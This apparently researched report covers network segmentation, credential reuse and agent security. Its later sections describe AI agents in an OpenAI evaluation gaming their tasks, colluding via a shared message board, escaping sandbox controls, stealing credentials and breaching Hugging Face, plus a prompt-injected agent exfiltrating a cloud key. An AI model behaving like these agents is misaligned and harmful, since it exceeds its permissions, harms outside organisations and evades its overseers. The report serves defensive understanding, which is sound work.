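A home router gives each device on the network a private address that works only locally. On the internet, all the devices share one public address. The router records each connection a device opens so that it can pass replies back to that device, a method called network address translation (NAT). An attempt to connect from the internet matches nothing in the record, so the router drops it. However, many household devices use Universal Plug and Play, a feature that automatically opens a way in through the router (Krebs on Security, 2016).

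NAT does not affect traffic between local devices. To reach a camera on the same network, a desktop broadcasts a request for the hardware address that matches the camera's private address. The camera replies, and the desktop sends its data directly to that address. The box people call a router usually also contains the switch and Wi-Fi access point that carry this data, but they forward it without applying the rules that protect the internet connection.

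An intruder can find the devices easily. Printers and televisions broadcast their names so that phones can find them, and a typical home network has only 254 possible addresses to try. Some lookup methods also accept an answer from any device on the network. NSA and CISA describe two Windows services that can look for a computer by sending a request to the whole local network. A hostile machine can pose as that computer and receive the user's name and a scrambled form of the password, which an attacker may be able to unscramble.

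### The home as a graph

The blast-radius graph described earlier had an arrow wherever control of one thing gave access to another. In a simpler graph of only the network, each device is a point, and an arrow runs from *u* to *v* if *u* can open a connection to *v*. Direction matters because a firewall can let the laptop open a connection to the file server but not the reverse.

The reachable set of a foothold *f*, written R(*f*), contains every other device that an intruder could get to by following one or more arrows. In a network of *n* devices, the exposure ratio is the size of that set divided by the number of other devices:

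exposure(*f*) = |R(*f*)| / (*n* − 1)

The ratio assumes that the intruder can take over every device on the way, so it usually overstates the danger. A camera with a strong, unique password counts as reachable even if the intruder cannot log in to it. But the ratio can also understate the danger, because it leaves out two routes described earlier: an altered file that the work laptop opens from the server, and a stolen code token.

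Suppose the home has 12 devices: the desktop, work laptop, file server and camera from the earlier example, plus a family laptop, two phones, a tablet, a printer, a television, a streaming box and a digital photo frame. On a flat network, each device can open connections to the other 11, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 arrows. From any foothold, the exposure ratio is 100% and every other device is one step away.

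The owner now splits the network in two. The desktop, camera, television, streaming box and photo frame go on one side, and the remaining seven devices go on the other. The router blocks all connections between the sides. An intruder on the desktop can reach only four of the 11 other devices, or 36%.

The agent can no longer file documents on the server, so the owner adds one exception that lets the desktop open connections to the file server. The desktop can now contact five devices directly instead of four. But the server can open connections to the six other devices on its side, so an intruder who takes it over can reach them too. The desktop's exposure ratio is back to 100%, with the work laptop two steps away. The exception has created a *transitive path*, a forbidden connection made indirectly through a system that both sides are allowed to reach. An intruder on the camera could also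 use this path, but would need one more step to reach the desktop first.

| Layout | Arrows, out of 132 | Devices the desktop can contact directly | Desktop's exposure ratio | Average exposure ratio over all 12 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 132 | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Split into five and seven | 62 | 4 | 36% | 47% |
| Split, with desktop allowed to contact the file server | 63 | 5 | 100% | 73% |
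| File server on a third network, unable to open connections | 57 | 5 | 45% | 46% |

The second step of the path requires control of the server, not just permission to store files on it. An administrator's password or a flaw in the server's software might give an attacker that control, but a login limited to one folder normally would not.

In the last row of the table, the owner removes the second step by moving the server to a third network, where the desktop and the six personal devices can contact it but it cannot open connections to anything. The server can still reply, because the firewall allows replies on connections that another device opened. The agent can file its documents, and the desktop's exposure ratio falls to 45%.

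### Measuring how segmented a network is

The owner of 12 devices can map which ones can reach each other, but a company with 10,000 machines has about 50 million pairs to check. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes a single score, *segmentedness*, that a company can estimate from a small sample. It is the share of all pairs of machines that the network's policy forbids from communicating directly. The score is 0 on a flat network and 1 on a network where no machine can contact another.

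To estimate the share of machine pairs that can connect, a tester picks pairs at random and tries several kinds of connection between the two machines. A pair counts as connected if any attempt succeeds. For a margin of error of ε, the tester needs at least *z*²/(4ε²) pairs, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A margin of 0.1 requires 1.96²/0.04 = 96.04 pairs, which rounds up to 97, and a margin of 0.05 requires 385. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network, just as an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a larger country.

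Dube tested the method on simulated networks of 100,000 machines and on records of five company networks with between 86 and 1,447 machines. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates closely matched the true values. In the company networks, between 1.7% and 10.2% of pairs were connected, meaning that the two machines exchanged traffic during the several days recorded. Many of the other pairs may have been able to connect but did not do so in that time.

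The small sample is less useful on a well-divided network. If 1.7% of pairs are connected, a margin of error of ten percentage points is much larger than the share being measured, and a sample of 97 pairs would include no connected pairs about 18% of the time. For samples that find none, Dube adds a prior assumption that about 1% of pairs are connected, and concludes with 95% confidence that the true share is below 1.5%. Without that assumption, the limit would be about 3%. Even at 1.5%, a network of 10,000 machines would have about 750,000 connected pairs, and an intruder may need only one of them.

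The score also leaves out indirect paths, as Dube acknowledges. In the 12-device home, the split blocks 35 of the 66 pairs, for a segmentedness of 53%. The exception for the file server lowers that only to 52%, although it raises the desktop's exposure ratio from 36% to 100%. A company could use segmentedness to notice that its network is becoming flatter, but not to decide whether a particular exception is safe.

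Some earlier measures did count indirect paths. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a university and a life-care organisation using several measures, including the number of pairs connected by a path of any length. The researchers reported improvements of 60% to 90% from microsegmentation (firewall rules for each machine or workload). Their baseline model let every machine contact every other, so a company that already has some internal barriers should expect a smaller gain. Dube prefers a simpler score because it needs no assumptions about how an attacker would behave.

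### What testers found in offices

NSA and CISA include missing segmentation in their unranked list of common misconfigurations. The list draws partly on tests by CISA's assessment teams, which had examined more than 1,000 network enclaves, or separate parts of networks, by October 2023. That figure counts all the enclaves the teams examined, not just those they found to be flat.

CISA (2024) counts 143 risk and vulnerability assessments across several critical infrastructure sectors in the 2023 fiscal year. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) counts 145 and gives the success rate of each intrusion technique. A technique can succeed because of a weak password, an unpatched server or an open network, so these rates do not show how many of the networks were flat.

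CISA's red teams imitate real attackers, and its reports on individual tests give more detail about what stopped the teams. In early 2023, one team broke into a large federal agency through an unpatched web server. It took over a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, using other servers as relays to reach those without internet access. But it could not get into the Windows part of the network because it had no valid login there.

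The team then entered the Windows network separately, through a phishing email, and found administrator passwords in an unprotected file. With Windows logins, it showed that an intruder could have crossed from the Solaris servers. The team had failed to cross earlier because it lacked a login, not because the network blocked it. CISA found that the agency's internal servers could reach almost any other host in the Windows domain, whatever its purpose or location, and that the most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. The team also moved into partner organisations. Nobody at the agency appeared to be investigating the intrusion when the team announced itself after five months. The staff who ran the Solaris network later discovered that several of its firewalls were misconfigured or switched off.

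CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test, lasting about three months, of a critical infrastructure organisation that had not properly separated its internet-facing servers from its internal network. The testers moved from a web server to several internal Linux servers within a week. After about two weeks they controlled a Windows domain controller, the server that manages logins, and could then move to nearly any Windows system.

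The team never found a path to the private subnet that held the industrial devices. However, it took over the workstation of an employee who monitored those devices, and used the workstation's authorised access to open their status and alarm display. It had too little time left to explore the display further, and it found no way to control the devices.

A third test, in 2022, targeted a large organisation that CISA (2023) describes as having a mature security posture. The team still moved between several geographically separate sites. CISA reports that a request for a second login factor kept the team out of one sensitive system, and that the team ran out of time to carry out a workable plan to enter another.

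In these three tests, login controls and lack of time stopped the testers more often than network barriers did. This is weak evidence against segmentation, since two of the organisations had too little of it, according to the reports. The industrial subnet is the clearest case where a barrier may have worked, although a real intruder could have kept looking for longer than three months. Three published cases also cannot show how often intruders spread through offices in general.

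### Kimwolf and the home network

Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that a botnet called Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, many of them behind home routers. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices under common control. Kimwolf's operators used the devices to knock websites offline and relay other people's traffic.

They got past the routers by using *residential proxies*, services that let customers send their internet traffic through other people's homes. A small program on a phone, computer or streaming box relays the traffic, often without the owner's knowledge, because the program came inside a free app or was preinstalled on the device. The program contacts the proxy service from inside the home, so the router allows the connection. The customer's traffic can then travel through that connection to other local devices, unless the proxy service blocks it.

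Most proxy services tried to block requests for private addresses. Benjamin Brundage, the founder of the security company Synthient, discovered that Kimwolf's operators had evaded the block with domain names that pointed to private addresses. They mainly exploited IPIDEA, which Krebs describes as the largest residential proxy network. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* says that IPIDEA fixed the flaw on 28 December 2025, 11 days after Synthient warned 11 proxy providers.

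The operators also needed devices they could get into. About two thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes, and almost all the models that Brundage bought and tested shipped with a debugging tool switched on that accepted commands without a password. When Synthient examined exposed devices in IPIDEA's network, 67% of the Android devices required no login. Any machine with an arrow to such a device in the reachability graph can send it commands. The owner may never notice, since the box can go on playing films.

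Krebs imagines a house guest whose phone contains a proxy program. Attackers use the phone to find and infect a photo frame and a TV box while the guest is on the Wi-Fi, and both devices stay infected after the guest goes home. In the flat 12-device home, the phone would be a thirteenth device, able to reach the other twelve. Krebs recommends a guest network for visitors, which is meant to keep their devices away from the household's, though this isolation sometimes fails.

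The agent's desktop could have the same role as the phone. Proxy programs also exist for Windows and Mac computers, so an agent could bring one in by installing a free tool, even if no attacker had targeted the household. The desktop could also be a target, because the split home above puts it on the same network as the streaming box and photo frame, the two kinds of device that Kimwolf is good at infecting. An intruder on either could try to take over the desktop, find the saved password and continue to the file server. An owner who moves everything untrusted onto one network should still keep the agent's machine separate from the cheap gadgets.

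### How often home intrusions spread

Kimwolf shows that attackers can reach devices behind home routers on a large scale, but not all of its two million infections involved lateral movement. Many of the requests that Synthient recorded were aimed at the device running the proxy program, not at other devices on its network. Many TV boxes came with such a program already installed, so attackers could enter the network through a box and infect that same box. The published figures do not separate these direct infections from those where attackers went through one device, such as a phone, to infect another.

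Counts of internet addresses are even less useful. Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week but estimated only a little over two million devices. One reason, according to the Chinese security company XLab, which Krebs quotes, is that home internet providers often change a customer's address, so one device can appear under several.

Data from organisations have a similar gap. Infoblox's *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* reports that nearly 25% of the company's cloud customers, mostly large organisations, had looked up a Kimwolf domain since 1 October 2025. Infoblox takes each lookup as a sign of a scan for vulnerable devices, not of an infection, and a scan may find no vulnerable device. In a second article, Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the proxy-tracking company Spur found residential proxies in nearly 300 government networks. Spur's co-founder, Riley Kilmer,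 cautioned that the affected devices might be on separate parts of those networks, where local access would be of little use.

The Kimwolf reports, like the company incident data discussed earlier, do not count footholds that never spread, so they cannot show what share did. Households are unlikely to supply the missing data because, as Krebs points out, most people have neither the tools nor the skills to tell which of their devices is infected.

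Dube's review describes a 2020 study by Osman and colleagues that compared ways of dividing a smart-home network and found fewer compromised devices when segmentation was stronger. This supports dividing the network, but does not show how often real intruders try to move between devices. Recordings of local traffic between smart-home devices would show which connections the devices normally open, but an intruder can also use connections that the devices have never needed.

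According to Krebs on Security, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure behind Kimwolf and three other botnets in March 2026. Together, the four had compromised more than three million devices. The takedown did not repair the TV boxes, so any that still accept commands without a password remain open to any attacker who can reach them.

The homeowner can test what the desktop can reach, but cannot look up the chance that an intruder on it would spread. In a home with 12 devices, this means trying to connect from the desktop to the other 11, then doing the same from each device it can reach. The owner should repeat the test after adding an exception, because one new allowed connection was enough to undo the split in the example.

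## Credential reuse: how one secret opens many systems

An arrow in the network graph shows only that one machine can open a connection to another. An intruder who opens that connection usually faces a login prompt. CISA's testers could not move from the federal agency's Solaris servers to its Windows machines because they had no valid login.

A machine usually verifies identity with a secret, such as a password, key or token. In most cases it checks only that the secret is correct, so a copy works as well as the original.

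Intruders can sometimes bypass a credential check by exploiting a software flaw, but often they don't need to. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from CIS, a publisher of secure configuration guides, cites Verizon's finding that 83% of incidents in which intruders gained higher permissions did not involve exploiting a vulnerability.

A secret can open many systems even if its owner never reused it, because one account may have permissions on many machines. Each machine an intruder enters may hold more secrets, which open further machines.

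### The secrets an agent can meet

Browsers, password managers and configuration files all store passwords. An agent encounters them when it works in a browser with saved logins or opens a project folder that contains a .env file. According to Kutscher, intruders looked for poorly protected credentials, for example in files and system settings, in 10.4% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and took credentials from password stores in 6.1%.

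Malware can also use an AI tool to search a victim's machine. In a case Mandiant investigated, a compromised software package installed a program called QUIETVAULT, which checked the machine for AI command-line tools. If it found any, it ran a ready-made prompt to find configuration files. It then looked for access tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that developers use, and copied any it found to a public page.

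People who set up several computers at once often give them all the same administrator password. An agent running on one of those computers with administrator rights encounters this password. On Windows, an intruder may not need the password itself, because the computer stores a scrambled form of it, called a hash, which some Windows login methods accept instead. Intruders logged in with a hash in 1.0% of Mandiant's investigations.

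SSH is the usual way to open a command line on a remote Linux machine. The user keeps a private key in a file, and each server keeps the matching public key. If someone uses one private key for a home server, a rented cloud machine and a code account, a thief who copies the file can access all three. A coding agent uses the key when it uploads code or restarts a server. Intruders moved between machines over SSH in 12.9% of Mandiant's investigations, though not always with a stolen key.

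A browser session begins when a website gives the browser a cookie after login. An agent that operates its owner's everyday browser can use every open session. Sophos describes a company whose employees entered their passwords on a fake login page and approved the second login step. Nearly a week later, the attacker reused a stolen session token without triggering another request for the second step, because the earlier approval was still valid. These tokens lasted 90 days by default.

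Cloud keys give programs access to rented servers and storage. Developers' tools often save these keys in a file in the user's home folder, where an agent running under the same user account can read them.

When someone links an app to an email account, the email provider gives the app an access token. An agent depends on such tokens for most of its connections to email, calendars and code. Intruders used application tokens in 5.3% of Mandiant's investigations.

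### How many intrusions involve valid credentials

The main 2026 datasets give shares from 9% to 67%, largely because they count different stages of an intrusion. This report takes some of Verizon's figures secondhand from Descope (2026), a company that sells login software.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Stolen credentials as the way in | 9% |
| Verizon | Credential abuse as the way in | 13% |
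| Kutscher | Valid accounts used at any stage | 17% |
| Verizon, quoted by Descope | Credential abuse at any stage | 39% |
| Sophos | Compromised credentials as the root cause, with no evidence of how the intruder got them | 42% |
| Sophos | All identity-related root causes, including phishing and password guessing | 67% |

Credentials have become a less common way in by the first two measures. Mandiant's figure fell from 16% in 2024, and both companies now find software exploits in just under a third of cases. Verizon's figure fell partly because the company added a category for pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, and moved some cases there. Under the previous year's method, the 13% would have been 16%.

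Sophos classifies cases by why the first attempt to get in worked, and groups phishing with stolen passwords. Adding Verizon's shares for phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%) to its 13% gives 35%. Adding voice and email phishing to Mandiant's figure gives 26%. Both totals are far below Sophos's 67%, so the definitions explain only part of the gap. Sophos's customer base may explain more of it. About 84% of its cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and in 59% of cases the victim had no multi-factor login or had not set it up fully.

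Mandiant's 17% figure for the use of valid accounts is probably too low, because intruders in the same investigations used remote services such as SSH and remote desktop 30.6% of the time, and these services normally require a login of some kind.

Once an agent's machine is a foothold, what happens next matters more to its owner than how the attacker got in. The 39% is the closest available figure, but it includes credentials used for the first entry and doesn't measure how often credentials allowed lateral movement.

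Verizon found that 73% of the ransomware victims it studied had a password-stealing infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* presents this as proof that stolen passwords lead to ransomware. But small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so many would have had a recent leak even if it had nothing to do with the attack. Comparing the victims with similar organisations that escaped ransomware would provide stronger evidence.

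### Accounts and machines as a graph

Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, studied how logins let an intruder spread, using a graph that links each account to the machines it can log in to. They assumed that an intruder on a machine gains every account that can log in there, and then every machine those accounts can open.

Suppose an office has a desktop, a file server and a laptop. Ana's account opens the desktop and the server, and Ben's opens the server and the laptop. An intruder on the desktop gains Ana's account and uses it to enter the server, then gains Ben's account there and uses it to enter the laptop. The intruder gets from the desktop to the laptop in two steps, even though no single account opens both.

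The researchers calculate this with a matrix **A** that has a row for each account and a column for each machine, with a 1 wherever the account can log in. The product **B** = **A**ᵀ**A** then gives, for each pair of machines, the number of accounts that open both. If **r** is a list with a 1 for each compromised machine and a 0 for every other, each step of the spread is

**r**ₜ₊₁ = T(**r**ₜ + **B** **r**ₜ)

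where T reduces any number above 1 to 1. In the office, **r** goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The calculation stops when **r** no longer changes, and *reachability* is the share of machines that then have a 1.

If Ana uses a separate account for the server, the desktop and the server no longer share an account, and the intruder is confined to the desktop. Ana can still use both machines but has to manage two logins.

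Chen and colleagues applied this idea to the logs of a large organisation with 5,863 user accounts, 4,474 machines and 8,413 lines between them. They simulated intrusions that began on five random machines and averaged ten trials. The best method they tried moved access to machines into new accounts, starting with the machines that the most accounts could open. Moving 15% of the lines, or about 1,260, cut reachability to nearly one third of its original value.

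The average account opened only 1.4 machines, so much of the spread probably passed through a few busy machines that many people shared. That would explain why separating access to them helped so much. This method also created the most extra accounts, and the researchers acknowledge that people may be reluctant to use several accounts for their daily work.

The result is early and comes from simulated intruders in one organisation. The model can overstate the danger, because an account that could log in to a machine may never have left a secret there. It can also understate the danger, because if Ana types her server password on the desktop, an intruder there can record it, and the separate account no longer protects the server. An agent has the same problem whenever it logs in to the server from the desktop, so its server account also needs narrow permissions.

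### Salesloft Drift: tokens held by a supplier

Drift was a chat assistant that Salesloft sold to businesses for their websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they kept their sales records, and the integration held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. In August 2025, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many of those customers.

Google tracks the group responsible as UNC6395. Kutscher reports that the group obtained a large number of integration tokens by compromising a software supplier, then exported customers' data in bulk with ordinary command-line tools. It ran automated scanners on the stolen data to find more passwords, keys and tokens, which could open more systems.

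The tokens worked over the internet, so the intruders did not have to cross any customer's local network, and even a perfectly divided office network would have made no difference. A second login step would not have helped either, because a token represents access the customer already approved.

In the blast-radius graph, this attack follows an arrow from the supplier to each customer's data. A homeowner who connects an agent to an email account through an outside company's service adds a similar arrow, even if the agent's desktop is on its own VLAN. The owner can remove that arrow only by revoking the token, or weaken it by reducing the token's permissions.

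Suppliers can be slow to fix such weaknesses. Verizon found that third-party companies took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts.

### AI workloads as a source of cloud credentials

An office may run its AI software on rented cloud machines instead of a desktop. *Breached in 86 seconds*, by two Microsoft researchers (Sharma and Sedai, 2026), reconstructs an attack on such a system from its activity records. The victim was an inference pod, a small group of containers that runs a trained model. A malicious software package entered the pod, and 86 seconds later the pod's cloud credentials had left the system. The attacker did not exploit any recorded software flaw or escape from the container.

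The credentials came from a service that the cloud provider runs for its own machines. A program in the pod can request a token from this service instead of keeping a key in a file. This is usually safer, but malicious code in the pod can make the same request. Sharma and Sedai found that they could not distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones by address or headers.

A compromised pod in a company's cluster (the group of machines that runs its pods) can expose three kinds of credential. Cluster tokens give access to internal services and other workloads. Credentials for the software pipeline give access to the repositories from which the company installs its programs and models. The pod's own cloud identity can control other resources in the company's cloud account if its permissions allow.

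The 86-second figure comes from a single attack, and Microsoft sells a product to detect such attacks. The list of credentials is more useful to a defender than the speed, because anyone can check which ones a given pod holds. Sharma and Sedai also report that 51% of the workload identities they observed were completely inactive. An owner could probably delete many of these without disrupting work.

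### The employee who pasted a prompt

An agent can also give away a stored cloud key without any malware, as it did in 24 of 25 runs of Anthropic's February 2026 test, described earlier. The prompt came in an email that looked like a normal request for help. Most of it described routine set-up work, but the steps included an instruction to read the key file and send it.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate shows how reliably this one attack worked and can't be applied to similar attacks. Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Its engineers conclude that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, namely a block on the outgoing message and a file boundary that kept the agent from reading the keys.

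After the test, when staff shared the prompt on the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat and might follow the prompt. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Separate accounts

An owner can start by giving the agent its own account on each service and removing the family's saved logins from the desktop. In the example home, the agent's file server account would have access to one folder, the camera would get a different password, and each computer would have its own administrator password. If the agent misbehaved, the owner could close its accounts without locking anyone else out, and could use the logs to see what those accounts had done.

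For the same reason, Kutscher recommends that a company give each integration its own identity. The report also warns against connecting backups to a company's central account system, because one stolen credential might then be enough to delete both the live data and the backups. At home, the agent's desktop should not store the login for the backups.

### Narrow, short-lived tokens

A narrow token permits only what the task requires. For example, an agent that sorts email needs to read and label messages but may not need to send them. Mandiant found integrations with far more permissions than they needed, including one kind that needed only to read logs but could have permission to edit or delete stored data.

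Shortening a token's life limits how long a thief can use it. If a theft is equally likely at any point in that life, the thief has half of it left on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. The shorter life helps against criminals who collect tokens to sell later, but it helps less against an automated attack, which may need only a few minutes.

An intruder who still controls the machine may also be able to obtain the next token. Many services issue a long-lived *refresh token* that the agent uses to request new short-lived ones. If the agent stores the two together, the intruder can copy both, and the short lifetime adds little protection.

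A service can also bind a token to one device and accept it only if the device proves that it holds a private key, so a copy of the token does not work on another computer. Sophos recommends token binding against the kind of theft in its case study. Binding does not stop an intruder from sending requests through the device itself, and neither do zero-trust checks on each request if the device and account are both approved.

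### A broker that holds the credential

The owner can go further and keep the real credential away from the agent. A *credential broker* is a program outside the agent's sandbox that adds the secret to requests on the agent's behalf. For the file server, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks the broker to save a file, and identifies itself with a temporary token that only the broker accepts.
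2. The broker checks the token and compares the request with its rules on which services, folders and actions the agent may use.
3. If the rules allow the request, the broker adds the file server's password and sends the request on.
4. The broker returns the server's reply to the agent without the password.

An intruder who controls the agent can steal only the temporary token, which is useless outside the sandbox if the broker accepts it only from there. The sandbox must also block the agent from reading the broker's files or memory. If the broker runs as an ordinary program under the same user account on the desktop, an intruder on the desktop may be able to steal its secrets too.

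Anthropic uses a similar separation in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the password store on their computer, while the virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a limited token for each session. The user can revoke this token without changing their own login. With this setup, an agent following the prompt in the February test would have found no cloud keys to send, unless the user had shared the folder containing them.

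A broker cannot stop a hijacked agent from misusing the permissions it has. If the agent may change files in the tax folder, it can send the broker requests to overwrite every tax record, and the broker will add the password to each one. The agent is then the confused deputy described earlier, acting with authority the broker supplies. Stricter rules can reduce the damage. Cowork, for example, lets users share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletion. A broker could also limit the number of changes per hour or require the owner's approval for large ones, although approval fatigue would weaken that check.

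A broker also does not protect secrets in the data it fetches. If someone has left a cloud key in a code repository, the agent can read it through a legitimate request. UNC6395 searched its stolen data for such keys. The owner therefore needs to scan the agent's files for secrets and move the known ones to the broker.

The broker becomes a valuable target because it holds many secrets in one place. Anthropic's engineers found flaws in the components they had built around established isolation software, though the software itself held up well. A homeowner who writes a broker from scratch should expect it to have flaws too. The most important files need protection that does not depend on the broker, such as a backup that neither the agent nor the broker has permission to change.

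## Agents that moved between systems on their own

In July 2026, AI agents with no human attacker behind them broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, making this the best-documented case so far of agents moving laterally on their own.

### What the agents were trying to do

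OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The models ran as agents in containers without a direct internet connection. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its products from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part.

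The agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. A home agent can also get a task it cannot complete, for example because a password has changed, and it may be most likely to look for a way around a restriction then.

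OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate with each other, but they left notes in a service that all of them could reach. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared tools and stolen credentials, so a password that one agent found was soon available to many others. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents involved at roughly 700.

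### The chain of boundaries

The agents crossed six boundaries on the way to Hugging Face's private source code. Most of these boundaries worked in some respect, but the agents found another way past them.

| Boundary | What let the agents through | What held |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sandbox | Full control of the virtual machine around the container | Network controls refused a direct internet connection |
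| Shared package service | Previously unknown flaws and, in June, a shared credential | After a rebuild on 6 July, administrator access stayed closed for a week |
| Accounts and machines on the open internet | Leaked logins and an application that required no login | The cloud provider's own isolation |
| Hugging Face's workers | Leaked user tokens and flaws in the software that opens datasets | The agents' outside machine had no direct network path to the workers |
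| Hugging Face's clusters | Secrets within the workers' reach and overbroad permissions | Some stolen credentials could read only one machine's records |
| Private VPN | A VPN key stored among a cluster's secrets | The agents' change to the source code never reached the product |

**From the sandbox to the internet.** The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let their containers contact Artifactory, a JFrog package service that stores copies of software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of its virtual machine tried to open an internet connection, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited a flaw to make Artifactory send requests on its behalf, which let it reach the internet indirectly.

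This was the second time agents had broken into the service. In June they had used another unknown flaw and a credential shared by many test machines to make themselves administrators. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the flawed function and had a rebuilt service running on 6 July. The repair left the service connected to both the test machines and the internet. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

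**From the internet to Hugging Face.** The agents next gained footholds outside OpenAI. They used a leaked login to store files in a stranger's account at a company OpenAI does not name. They also took over a test application that required no login, which a customer was running on the cloud provider Modal. They did not get past Modal's isolation between customers.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed uploads and posted them on the message board. Hugging Face has machines, called workers, that automatically open uploaded datasets. The agents used a specially made dataset to exploit flaws in the workers' software, extracting a worker's secrets and, about 11 hours later, running commands on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. They had no direct connection to these machines, so they sent commands and received results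 through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site.

A worker's service token could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and that tool listed about 54 destinations. The worker processed datasets and had no obvious need for this secret. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

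A GPT-5.6 agent that broke into a different worker gained much less access. It stole that machine's temporary credentials, but they let it read only the machine's own records, and the cluster rejected its wider requests. Both agents started from a worker, but they could reach different amounts of the system because their credentials permitted different things.

A virtual private network (VPN) lets an approved outside machine connect as if it were on the company's own network. Hugging Face's code repositories accepted connections only from its VPN. The agents found a VPN key among the secrets in the clusters, used it to enrol the machine they controlled at Modal, and downloaded four private repositories. One agent also altered a private repository and proposed the change, but it was never merged.

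*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of the damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test and its solutions. They also read operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

### The speed of the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, an average of about five a minute. The total includes preparation on the machine at Modal, so many actions did not touch Hugging Face.

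The agents stood out more for persistence and breadth than for the speed of any one step. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 on 11 July and had the VPN key at 20:18, about four hours later. Criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to make their first lateral movement, according to CrowdStrike. The two times are not directly comparable, because the agents reached other systems before they found the VPN key.

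The two companies' records also disagree in places. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* uses Hugging Face's data to place the first recovered command with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table places the first confirmed one at 11:34. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs it recovered while stopping the intrusion, so its count includes only the actions in the logs that survived.

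### Two missed warnings

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a machine in the research environment trying to make connections across the network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

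The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline the same day. But the incident response leaders did not understand why the message board mattered, and the tests restarted two days later.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security alerts helped identify the attack. Dubach dates the end of the agents' access to 13 July, two days after they entered production. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its weekend cover had been too slow.

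When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its internal systems. On 20 July, 23 days after the first warning, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

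The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. While people investigated during those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also escaped from a container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel and gained full control of the machine underneath. In a separate run that day, agents found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to create a new administrator login. Removing the earlier intruders' accounts had not prevented this because copies of the key remained.

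Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both missed warnings, which came earlier, and the 19 July break-in to OpenAI's own systems. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser.

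### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. In each incident, a Claude model entered an outside organisation's real systems.

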